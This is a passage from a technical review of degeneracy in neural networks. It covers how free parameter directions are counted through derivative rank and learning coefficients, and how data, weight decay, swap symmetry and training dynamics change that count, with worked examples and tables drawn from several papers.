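flat directions. The first term counts directions that the outputs ignore, the second counts linear relations among the activations, and the third is what remains for synchronization. Bushnaq and colleagues use q² for the remainder, which is correct when ρ = q. For two synchronized neurons with ten incoming weights each, the formula gives:

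| Weights of the pair | Outputs | q | ρ | Ignored | Relations | Remainder | Flat directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 of 22 |
| Unrelated | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 of 30 |
| Same incoming, unrelated outgoing | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 of 30 |
| Same incoming, same outgoing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 of 30 |

### Free directions that close one another

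The 16 flat directions in the last row are not all free at once. The simplest example is the cross, L = w₁²w₂². Once w₁ moves from 0 to 0.5, the loss becomes 0.25w₂², and w₂ is no longer free. Bushnaq and colleagues call such directions interacting. By contrast, if the loss on three parameters is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ can vary independently without limit and fill a plane.

Volume gives the right count in both cases. If w₁ and w₂ range between −1 and 1, the region where w₁²w₂² is below ε has area 4ε^(1/2)·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The effective parameter count is therefore

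2λ(ε) = 1 − 2/(2 + log(1/ε))

which is 0.70 at ε = 0.01, 0.82 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.90 at ε = 0.00000001. It slowly approaches 1, so two interacting free directions are worth one degree of freedom in the limit. Fractions are possible as well. For w₁²w₂⁴ the count approaches ½, so the two directions are worth 1.5.

Duplicate neurons produce the same cross in a real network. Give the two neurons incoming weights w + z and w − z, and outgoing weight vectors u + y and u − y. Their combined effect is

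(u + y)(w + z)ᵀ + (u − y)(w − z)ᵀ = 2uwᵀ + 2yzᵀ

At exact duplicates, y and z are both zero. Either the incoming or the outgoing weights can then move apart, but moving both generally adds the term yzᵀ. With ten incoming weights and five outputs, moving the incoming weights gives a 12-dimensional family of equivalent settings, and moving the outgoing weights gives a 7-dimensional one. The families share 3 dimensions, so together they account for all 12 + 7 − 3 = 16 flat directions. The Hessian has rank 14, but the effective parameter count approaches 30 − 12 = 18. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found that training noise pulls neurons towards such duplicates.

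Bushnaq and colleagues also ask when free directions in different parts of a network interact. If two modules share no variables, a change inside one can't affect the other, so their degrees of freedom can be summed. If the first module feeds some of its activations into the second, only the directions that keep those activations fixed are guaranteed not to interact with the second module's directions. Each shared activation therefore reduces the number of directions with this guarantee.

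The strength of the connection matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that a connection of weight w removes a fraction 1 − 2·log w/log ε of what a connection of weight 1 would remove. At ε = 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 removes half as much, and a weight of 0.01 removes nothing. They treat this as a rough guide because it assumes the shared activations act as independent constraints. They also hold the weights between modules fixed, so their argument does not show that modular networks have fewer effective parameters overall.

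### The rank of the whole derivative

A direct count makes this bookkeeping unnecessary. For a batch of n inputs, the derivatives of the network's K outputs on each input with respect to its N parameters form a matrix with nK rows and N columns. The rank of this matrix is the batch functional dimension, and N minus the rank is the number of flat directions. This count already accounts for every overlap between mechanisms and layers.

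Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the firing patterns almost surely determine this rank. For a fixed batch, parameter space divides into finitely many open regions, apart from a set of zero volume. Within each region, every hidden neuron keeps the same firing pattern on the batch, and the rank is constant.

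A ReLU network with fixed firing patterns and a linear output layer is a polynomial in its weights. The rank of a matrix is the size of its largest square submatrix with a nonzero determinant. Here these determinants are also polynomials in the weights, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. So for given firing patterns, the rank takes its highest value at almost all weights that produce them.

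The rank is constant inside each of these regions, so every flat direction there is also free. Interacting directions can arise only at the exceptional weights, including those where two neurons are exact duplicates or a neuron's weights are all zero.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues work through a network with a single hidden neuron, f(x) = u·ReLU(wx + b) + c, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It has four parameters and six possible firing patterns:

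| Inputs that turn the neuron on | Rank | Free directions | What can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 3 | w, b and u |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 2 | The rescaling, and w and b together so that the one active preactivation stays fixed |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | The rescaling |
| All three | 2 | 2 | The rescaling and the bias shift of an always-on neuron |

The example also illustrates their explanation of why training might favor low ranks. Across the three inputs, this network's outputs can't both rise and fall, so it can't fit the targets (0, 1, 0). Its closest outputs are (0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0). In both cases the neuron is on for exactly one input, so the rank is 2, although other weights have rank 3. In general, when the targets lie outside the set of possible outputs, the best fit lies on the boundary of that set, where the dimension is often lower. Bona-Pellissier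 and colleagues call this geometry-induced implicit regularization. For larger networks, their evidence for it is experimental.

### Ranks of digit classifiers

The experiments used classifiers trained on 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of equal width w, and ten outputs, which gives 2w² + 797w + 10 parameters. Rescaling each of the 3w hidden neurons always gives one free direction, so the rank can't exceed 2w² + 794w + 10. Each network's rank was computed on three sets of inputs: the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 vectors of random Gaussian noise.

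| Width | Parameters | Highest possible rank | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 9,862 | 9,826 | Smallest tested width with no training errors; test error 10.1% |
| 25 | 21,185 | 21,110 | A gap between training and test ranks opens beyond this width |
| 30 | 25,720 | 25,630 | Used to follow the rank during training |
| 50 | 44,860 | 44,710 | Used with random labels |
| 60 | 55,030 | 54,850 | Used with random labels |
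| 85 | 82,205 | 81,950 | Largest tested width; test error 5.8% |

After 1,000 passes through the training images, the rank on random inputs was nearly always the highest possible, but the ranks on real images were lower. In the narrower networks, the training and test ranks were almost equal, so more digit images would probably not have raised them. As the width increased, both ranks fell further below the maximum, and the training rank fell below the test rank.

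This contrast is the clearest evidence that the freedom comes from the data, because each comparison uses the same weights and changes only the inputs. An architecture-wide symmetry, or a neuron that no input can turn on, would lower the rank by the same amount on random inputs as on digits. The number of inputs does not explain the difference either. At width 30, the test set and the random set both had 20,000 inputs. Even the 6,000 training images give 60,000 output values, which is more than the number of parameters at any width up to 60. At width 85, however, the shortage of training images is enough to guarantee at least 22,205 flat directions.

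Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained the network of width 30 for 3,000 passes, although it made no errors on the training images after 120. The rank on the training images fell throughout training, and the rank on the test images fell more slowly. The rank on random inputs fell from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769, so at the end random inputs left at most 951 directions free, 90 of which were rescalings. In most of the other training runs, the rank on random inputs stayed at or very close to the maximum.

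(These ranks must describe the ten output scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Since the probabilities ignore a shift of all the scores, using them would free another 31 directions at width 30 and put a rank of 25,630 out of reach.)

Two further experiments changed the data. In the first, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added noise to the images, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and trained a network of width 30 at each noise level. The rank on the training images rose with the noise and came close to the maximum at the strongest level. They attribute this to the noise making the inputs more varied and the task harder, which changes the firing patterns. Part of the cause may also be that noise fills in blank pixels. In clean digits, a pixel that is blank in every image leaves 30 first-layer weights free, and noise removes this freedom directly. Blank pixels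 can't explain why the rank falls during training, though, because the images stay the same.

The second experiment kept the images but replaced up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every training label, but at width 30 the test error rose from 8% to 73%. The ranks on training and test images increased between 0 and 500 random labels and then stayed roughly level. At widths 50 and 60 they increased more clearly, especially on the training images. Since the images did not change, the increase must come from what the networks learned. The number of free directions thus depends on both the inputs and the weights, and a network that must memorize arbitrary labels has fewer of them.

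### Counting over all possible inputs

The mathematical theory mostly concerns the highest rank that any batch can reach, which Grigsby and colleagues introduced in 2022 as the functional dimension of a parameter setting. It counts the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function anywhere, so N minus the functional dimension counts only the directions that are free for all inputs. A large and varied enough batch reaches this maximum rank. If the training set falls short of it, the difference between the two ranks counts the free directions that depend on the data.

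Bona-Pellissier and colleagues study a close variant, which they can estimate from random inputs. They prove that the firing patterns a network can produce determine its value, and that a network that can produce additional patterns has a value at least as high. For a network with K outputs and maximum rank r, reaching that rank takes between r/K and r well-chosen inputs. At width 30, r = 25,630, so it takes between 2,563 and 25,630 inputs.

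Random inputs come with a weaker guarantee. Let p be the probability that a random input lands in the network's rarest linear region, meaning the least likely combination of neurons being on and off. If n* well-chosen inputs are required, 2n*/p or more random inputs are enough to make failure unlikely. At width 30, with p at one in a million, that is over 5 billion inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees little for samples of 20,000. This doesn't matter when the measured rank equals the theoretical maximum, since the true rank can't be higher, but the final value of 24,769 could be an underestimate.

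How often do networks have no extra freedom before training? Grigsby and colleagues estimated this in 2023 from their small random networks, which had one output. Each estimate used 100 times as many random inputs as the highest possible rank. The input had the same dimension as the hidden layers, and depth counts the layers of weights. The following shares of networks reached the highest possible rank:

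| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The true shares can only be higher, since a finite sample may miss part of the rank. Greater depth makes extra freedom more common, perhaps because neuron activity varies more in deep networks, so more neurons are dead or hide folds from earlier layers. Greater width makes extra freedom rarer when the input dimension grows too, but made it slightly more common when the input dimension was fixed at 5. Most of the MNIST networks had full rank on random inputs, which is not surprising because they have 784 inputs.

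These estimates raise the question of which architectures can reach the expected dimension, N minus the number of hidden neurons. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that networks whose layers never get wider can do so. Grigsby and colleagues showed the same for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar settled nearly all remaining cases in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proving that every deep ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two can reach the expected dimension.

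A chain of single neurons shows why width one is different. Each neuron applies a linear function and a ReLU to the output of the one before it, so the chain's output can only be level, then sloped, then level. Four numbers describe any such function: the two heights and the two points where the slope starts and ends. With three hidden neurons, the chain has eight parameters and an expected dimension of 5, but its actual dimension is at most 4.

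The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not imply that most weight settings lack extra freedom. It guarantees that each architecture it covers has an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to swaps and rescalings. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights that have additional free directions even though no network with fewer neurons in its layers computes the same function. Removing unnecessary neurons therefore does not always remove the extra freedom.

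*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks with two hidden layers and a linear output layer. For typical weights in a network with a bottleneck, it describes every equivalent weight setting. The description depends only on the signs of the weights and gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function.

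In these networks, if any neuron in the second hidden layer is on anywhere along a fold from the first hidden layer, every other typical parameter setting that computes the same function must have the same fold. A first-layer fold can move without changing the function only if the whole second layer is off everywhere along the fold, which hides it from the output.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, determines its own weights up to swaps and rescalings, but the complete network does not. This redundancy comes from composing the layers, so examining them one pair at a time can't reveal it. This is a strong argument for using the derivative of the whole network, because its rank reflects any continuous freedom that arises this way. However, the rank does not count separate weight settings that compute the same function.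 For instance, max(0, p) equals p + max(0, −p), so a network can reverse a neuron's orientation without changing its function if its always-on neurons can supply the missing p, and no path of free directions needs to connect the two settings.

### What limits the exact count

Computing the rank takes a lot of computation and memory. For the network of width 30 and 20,000 images, the matrix has 200,000 rows and 25,720 columns, or about 5 billion entries, which take 21 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that for large networks or batches, the bottleneck is finding the rank rather than building the matrix. They suggest that a faster method might compute the rank directly from the firing patterns.

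One can replace the matrix with a square one of the same rank, with either N or nK rows. The N-row matrix is the Hessian of the behavioral loss, up to a constant. Grigsby and colleagues call the nK-row matrix the batch neural tangent kernel, and its entries are the dot products of pairs of output gradients. This replacement helps when N or nK is small. For Pythia 31M, the Hessian would have almost 10¹⁵ entries and take up nearly 4,000 terabytes, and the kernel would be even larger with a realistic amount of text.

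Rounding errors cause a second problem. Computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so software measures the rank by counting those above a cutoff. NumPy's default cutoff is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the rounding precision. With 200,000 rows, this is 2.4% of the largest singular value in 32-bit arithmetic, but only about 4 parts in 100 billion in 64-bit arithmetic. If the cutoff is coarse, the measured rank can fall during training just because the largest singular value grows, which raises the cutoff. This is probably not the main cause of the fall in the MNIST networks, since a coarse cutoff would make it hard for the measured rank to reach its exact maximum on random inputs.

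The cutoff also makes the count depend on the network's parameterization. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function and the exact rank unchanged. But the gradients with respect to the incoming weights become 1,000 times smaller, which may push some singular values below the cutoff.

Even a perfect rank calculation would miss directions that are nearly free. In the earlier example of two duplicate neurons with five outputs, the rank is 14 if the copies are exact. If they differ even slightly in both their incoming and outgoing weights, the rank generally jumps to 26. At a tolerance well above the effect of that difference, the effective parameter count is still about 18. The exact rank is therefore misleading for networks that training has brought close to, but not exactly to, an exceptional setting.

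Estimating the learning coefficient addresses both the choice of tolerance and the amount of computation. Where the rank is constant around the trained weights, twice the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss equals the rank in the limit of small ε. The estimator of Lau, Furman and colleagues also works when the rank is not constant. It moves the weights randomly near their trained values and records the average increase in loss. If weights with loss L appear in proportion to e^(−L/T), each quadratic direction adds T/2 to the average, each quartic direction adds T/4, and a free direction adds nothing. Dividing the total by T gives the learning coefficient λ, with T serving as the tolerance.

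This requires only repeated loss and gradient calculations, so it is feasible for models with billions of parameters. However, the result is a single number that does not identify the free directions and mixes data-dependent freedom with the symmetries of the architecture. Most published estimates also use the training loss instead of the behavioral loss. Repeating the digit comparison on a language model would remove the contribution of the symmetries. If the weights are fixed and the behavioral loss is computed on two datasets, the symmetries contribute equally to both estimates and cancel in the difference.

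## How the data, weight decay and training change which directions are free

Whether a direction is free depends on the dataset. Adding inputs can remove exactly free directions but not create them, because each new input adds K rows to the matrix of output gradients, and extra rows can only raise its rank or leave it unchanged. The same holds for paths through parameter space, since a path that keeps the outputs constant on a dataset also keeps them constant on every subset of it.

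Adding data can either increase or decrease the number of directions that are free within a tolerance, because the behavioral loss is an average over the dataset. For example, changing a weight that matters only for medical texts may push the loss above the tolerance when the dataset contains only those texts, but not when they are a small fraction of a larger dataset. The weight then counts as free.

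### A weight that matters only after a shift

Suppose two activations are equal on every training input, so that the layer is silent along the direction (1, −1). A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ receives (w₁ + w₂)·a₁, and only the sum of the weights matters. Now the inputs shift, and the second activation is sometimes only half the first:

| Weights | Preactivation on (1, 1), as in training | Preactivation on (1, 0.5), after the shift | Sum of squared weights |
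| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (5, −2) | 3 | 4 | 29 |

These neurons all give the same outputs on the training data. Under plain gradient descent, every update to the weights is a multiple of (1, 1), so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. A neuron that starts with a difference of 7 and learns a sum of 3 ends at (5, −2). Its response to the shifted input therefore depends partly on its random initialization.

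### Weight decay picks one of the equivalent settings

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In the example, the training data push the sum w₁ + w₂ back towards 3 but don't affect the difference w₁ − w₂, so the difference keeps shrinking. The weights therefore drift towards (1.5, 1.5), which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that sums to 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the general argument. Rotating a layer's coordinates to match its principal directions leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so weight decay also shrinks the rotated weights that multiply activity along a silent direction. Once these weights reach zero, activity along that direction in new inputs has no effect on the network's output. For example, the input (1, 0.5) is the sum of (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, −0.25). The second part contributes nothing to the neuron with weights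 (1.5, 1.5), so the neuron responds as it would to (0.75, 0.75).

Bushnaq and colleagues present this as one way that weight decay improves generalization. They are right if the new activity is noise, but sometimes the new activity carries information. If the second activation fails and drops to zero, a neuron with weights (3, 0) still gives the correct value of 3, while one with weights (1.5, 1.5) gives 1.5. If the first activation fails instead, the first neuron gives 0 and the second still gives 1.5. Small weights therefore limit the worst error, here to 1.5 instead of 3, but don't guarantee the right answer.

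Weight decay can also be slow. In the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, decay shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000 per step, so halving it takes about 69,000 steps. After a short training run, weights that act on silent directions may still be far from zero.

For directions with very small activations, the strength of the weight decay penalty acts as a threshold. Suppose the loss along a direction is s²(w − w*)², where s is the size of the activations and w* is the value that fits the data best. Adding a penalty μw² moves the minimum to w*·s²/(s² + μ), which is half of w* when s² = μ and close to zero when s² is much smaller than μ.

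### Whether the penalty removes the freedom

One objection is that networks trained with weight decay are not degenerate, because the Hessian of their loss has no zero eigenvalues. In the example, the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² has second derivatives of 4 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Adding μ(w₁² + w₂²) raises both by 2μ and replaces the line of minima with a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 3/(2 + μ).

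The calculation is correct, but degeneracy is a property of the outputs, and the behavioral loss contains no penalty. All weights with the same sum lie on a line and still give the same outputs on the training data. The penalty selects one point on that line, but anyone who wants to remove a connection after training can still move along the line until one weight is zero.

Some directions stay flat even with the weight decay penalty, because rotations preserve the sum of squared weights. In an attention head of width 64, inserting a rotation and its inverse between the value and output matrices changes neither the function nor the penalty. These rotations account for 2,016 of the head's 4,096 free directions.

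The same argument applies to data-dependent freedom. A synchronized block of |S| ReLU neurons with linearly independent weights has |S|(|S| − 1) new free directions and half as many independent rotations. Rotations need some negative entries in the mixing matrix C, but these entries are harmless if they are small enough.

Weight decay can even add Hessian-flat directions. If the network doesn't need a neuron, weight decay pushes its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, where the loss gradients with respect to both vanish.

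### Networks built without swap symmetry

Two networks trained separately on the same task often learn similar features but in different neurons. Averaging their weights then usually gives a poor network, because the average combines unrelated neurons. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging often fixes this.

Making every neuron different in advance, for instance by giving each a different set of missing connections, removes this swap symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that such networks can still behave as if their neurons were interchangeable, because the differences don't show up on the data.

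They study layers in which neuron i has the weights

fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training changes only wᵢ, while fᵢ and dᵢ are fixed and the same in every run. A zero in dᵢ means that training can't change that weight.

#### Which functions a neuron can compute

The theory assumes that all inputs to the layer lie in a k-dimensional subspace of its d-dimensional input space. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace. On these inputs, the neuron's function depends only on the k numbers

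aᵢ = Uᵀ(fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ)

If the trainable weights can produce every possible aᵢ, all the neurons in the layer can compute exactly the same functions on the data. For example, a neuron with no connection to a certain pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. Such a neuron has r − k free directions if it has r trainable weights.

Bürgin and colleagues also prove that different values of aᵢ give different functions. For ReLU neurons, their proof requires the data to include a spanning set of inputs together with their negatives. Activations taken directly from a previous ReLU can't meet this condition because they are never negative. When the condition fails, different values of aᵢ may give the same function, which only adds freedom.

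#### What each function costs

Neurons that can compute the same functions may need weights of very different sizes to do so. Bürgin and colleagues define the cost of a function as the smallest length of wᵢ that produces it. With vᵢ = Uᵀfᵢ and Sᵢ = Uᵀ Diag(dᵢ)² U, the squared cost is

(aᵢ − vᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (aᵢ − vᵢ)

In one of their examples, the inputs have the form (α, 0.1α, β, 0.1β), with their small constant set to 0.1. Neuron 1 connects to the first and fourth entries, and neuron 2 to the second and third. Neuron 1 can compute α with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to compute β, while neuron 2 needs a weight of 10 for α and 1 for β. The squared weights add up to 2 if neuron 1 computes α and neuron 2 computes β, and to 200 if they swap roles. Weight decay therefore favors the first assignment, although both are possible.

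Random missing connections rarely create such large differences. If the variation in the data is spread over many input entries, every neuron receives about the same share of it, so the weight decay penalty for computing a given function is about the same for each neuron.

Large fixed weights distinguish neurons better because they give each neuron its own starting point vᵢ. Swapping neurons i and j adds about 2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/μ to the sum of squared weights, where μ is now the average squared entry of dᵢ. In a low-dimensional subspace, however, many starting points are close together. For m neurons, the smallest distance between two starting points is at least of order √k · m^(−2/k) times the scale of the fixed weights.

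#### Merging separately trained networks

To test this, Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of networks with 64 neurons per layer and large fixed weights on artificial data with five classes. The inputs had 128 entries but varied in only k dimensions. They averaged the weights of each pair without reordering the neurons and compared the resulting network's accuracy with that of the two originals.

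| k | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Drop in training accuracy after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

The order matches the theory, but each drop is the average of only two pairs, and changing k also changes the classification task.

They also trained eight pairs of each type of network on real images, using fully connected networks for MNIST digits and convolutional ones for CIFAR-10. When the fixed weights were all zero, averaging failed without reordering, as it did for ordinary fully connected networks. Reordering helped about as much as it did in ordinary networks. By an earlier theorem, these missing connections remove the swap symmetry, yet the trained networks behaved as if they still had it. With large fixed weights, averaging worked without reordering in the fully connected networks and to some degree in the convolutional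 ones.

Another experiment kept the data two-dimensional but varied how many input entries they occupied. Each input had 20 entries, with t copies each of two random numbers, a and b, and zeros elsewhere. The network had 128 neurons, each connected to each entry with 15% probability, and learned to compute max(0, a + b). Averaging worked with few copies but failed with many.

With one copy of each number, a neuron has a 2.25% chance of being connected to both a and b, so only about 3 of the 128 neurons can compute a + b. With ten copies of each, the chance is 65%, so about 83 neurons can compute the sum, and separate training runs can use different ones.

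Real activations never lie exactly in a subspace. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the part of the inputs outside the subspace has a mean square of τ, the outputs of two ReLU neurons that agree inside it have a mean squared difference of at most 2(L₁² + L₂²)τ, where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of their weight vectors. This bound is 4τ if both lengths are 1, and 202τ if one is 1 and the other is 10. A swap that needs large weights may therefore also be less exact.

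### Learning in stages from small weights

The free directions in a trained network also depend on the path training took. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies networks that learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss separated by sudden drops. It explains these stages using sets of weights that training cannot leave once it is exactly on them. The analysis uses gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent on the whole dataset as the step size goes to zero.

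During training, duplicate neurons stay identical, a ReLU neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. In each case, a narrower network could compute the same function. Proportional neurons meet the conditions for all three mechanisms in this section, so training near these configurations can produce all three at once.

Networks that start with very small weights begin near the set where every neuron is zero. They then move close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. When they leave it, they typically start using one or a few more neurons and approach the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why networks don't start using all the additional neurons at once.

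In linear networks, weights grow exponentially along each singular direction of the correlation between inputs and outputs in the data, at a rate proportional to that direction's singular value sₖ. If all weights start at size δ, those along the second direction reach only about δ^(1 − s₂/s₁) by the time those along the first reach 1. For δ = 0.001 and s₂ half of s₁, this is about 0.03. All the neurons therefore grow along the same direction, so the weight matrices have low rank.

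In networks whose units depend quadratically on their weights, such as simplified attention heads, one unit becomes large while the others remain near zero because the units start at different random values. In the simple model dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.04.

Simulations support this distinction. Making the nonzero singular values equal removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in simplified attention. Adding units shortened the plateaus in simplified attention and had little effect in linear networks. Larger random starting weights weakened the stages in both.

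The number of free directions falls during this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues don't count them, but the block formula gives the count for a linear network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. When the network has learned r directions and the weights along the others are zero, 2,000 − r(20 − r) of its 2,000 parameter directions are Hessian-flat. That leaves 1,981 flat directions when it has learned one direction, 1,964 when it has learned two and 1,900 when it has learned all ten. In practice the weights along the unlearned directions are small instead of zero, so these counts apply only within a tolerance.

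These special sets of weights come from the architecture, although the data influence which ones the network approaches. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether particular datasets create additional sets. ReLU neurons that fire on the same training examples seem to provide a case where they do. On each example, these neurons are either all inactive or all active, and when active they jointly compute a linear function. Gradient flow therefore preserves any linear relation among their combined incoming and outgoing weights until one of the neurons changes which examples it fires on.

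### Networks that stop learning

The same kind of redundancy can build up late in training. A network trained on a long series of tasks may learn new tasks less well than a freshly initialized one, a problem called loss of plasticity. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, attribute it to two traps. In the first, neurons whose activation function has zero slope on every input, such as dead ReLU neurons, stay frozen. In the second, neurons with equal activations and equal downstream derivatives, called clones, stay clones as training continues.

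Clones can have different weights, as long as the row sums of the matrix connecting one group of clones to another are all equal and the column sums are all equal. For example, if two clones feed two other clones, the four connecting weights can all be 2, or the rows can be (1, 3) and (3, 1). Training by gradient descent or Adam, with any choice of batches, keeps the row sums equal to each other, and likewise the column sums.

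Ordinary weight decay doesn't separate the clones, although Joudaki and colleagues warn that weight decay might break some of these symmetries. It multiplies all weights by the same factor, so equal sums stay equal, and (1, 3) and (3, 1) move closer together.

To test the trap, networks were trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled in width with clones, and trained for another 500 epochs. In fully connected networks, the clones remained identical under both gradient descent and Adam, but began to separate after a single step with noise 1% the size of the gradient. Vision transformers also left the trap after a small disturbance but didn't move far from it.

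One experiment tested whether such states arise without deliberate cloning. The 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet were divided into 40 tasks of five classes each, and four types of network were trained on the tasks in order, with 500 steps per task, Adam and no weight decay. As training accuracy fell over the series, the share of dead neurons rose in the fully connected and convolutional networks, and the share of duplicates rose in the vision transformer. The effective rank of the activations also fell. Normalization layers generally reduced both dead neurons and duplicates.

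Freedom appears to rise, but the tests for dead and duplicate neurons are loose. A neuron counts as dead if its activation is practically zero on more than 95% of inputs, so many useful neurons in a sparsely active model such as OPT 6.7B would count as dead. Two neurons count as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations exceeds 0.95. Suppose two neurons have a similarity of exactly 0.95, have activations of size 1, and feed the output directly. A unit step along their difference direction then changes the output by about 0.22, so the weights can move only about 0.045 along it at a tolerance of ε = 0.0001.

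Joudaki and colleagues also suggest why training leads to these traps. They prove that, when preactivations are normally distributed, a nonlinear activation function reduces every correlation between neurons except 0, 1 and −1. ReLU neurons do this most strongly when they are rarely on. From this they infer that pressure for varied features produces dead neurons, and that stable features end up either uncorrelated or cloned. The inference is plausible but unproved, because the theorem covers what one layer does to correlations, not how training changes the weights.

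### Why freedom falls in one case and rises in the other

The two studies cover different phases of training. Zhang and colleagues start with tiny weights, where nearly every direction is flat, and follow the network as it uses more neurons. Joudaki and colleagues follow networks through many tasks, long after they have learned the first. The fall in gradient rank during long training on MNIST also suggests that the number of free directions can rise late, even when the task stays the same.

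Noise from small batches may also draw similar neurons together. Suppose each batch multiplies the difference between two nearly identical neurons by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient flow, which averages over the data, predicts that the neurons separate. But two steps, one of each kind, multiply the difference by 0.9, so over many steps the difference almost always shrinks. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found such attraction towards identical neurons in image classifiers. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) links this attraction to loss of plasticity and argues that gradient flow can mispredict training on finite batches.

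A network could therefore lose free directions while it learns its first task and regain some later. Testing this would require measuring one network throughout training, from very small starting weights to long after it has fitted the data, which neither study does.
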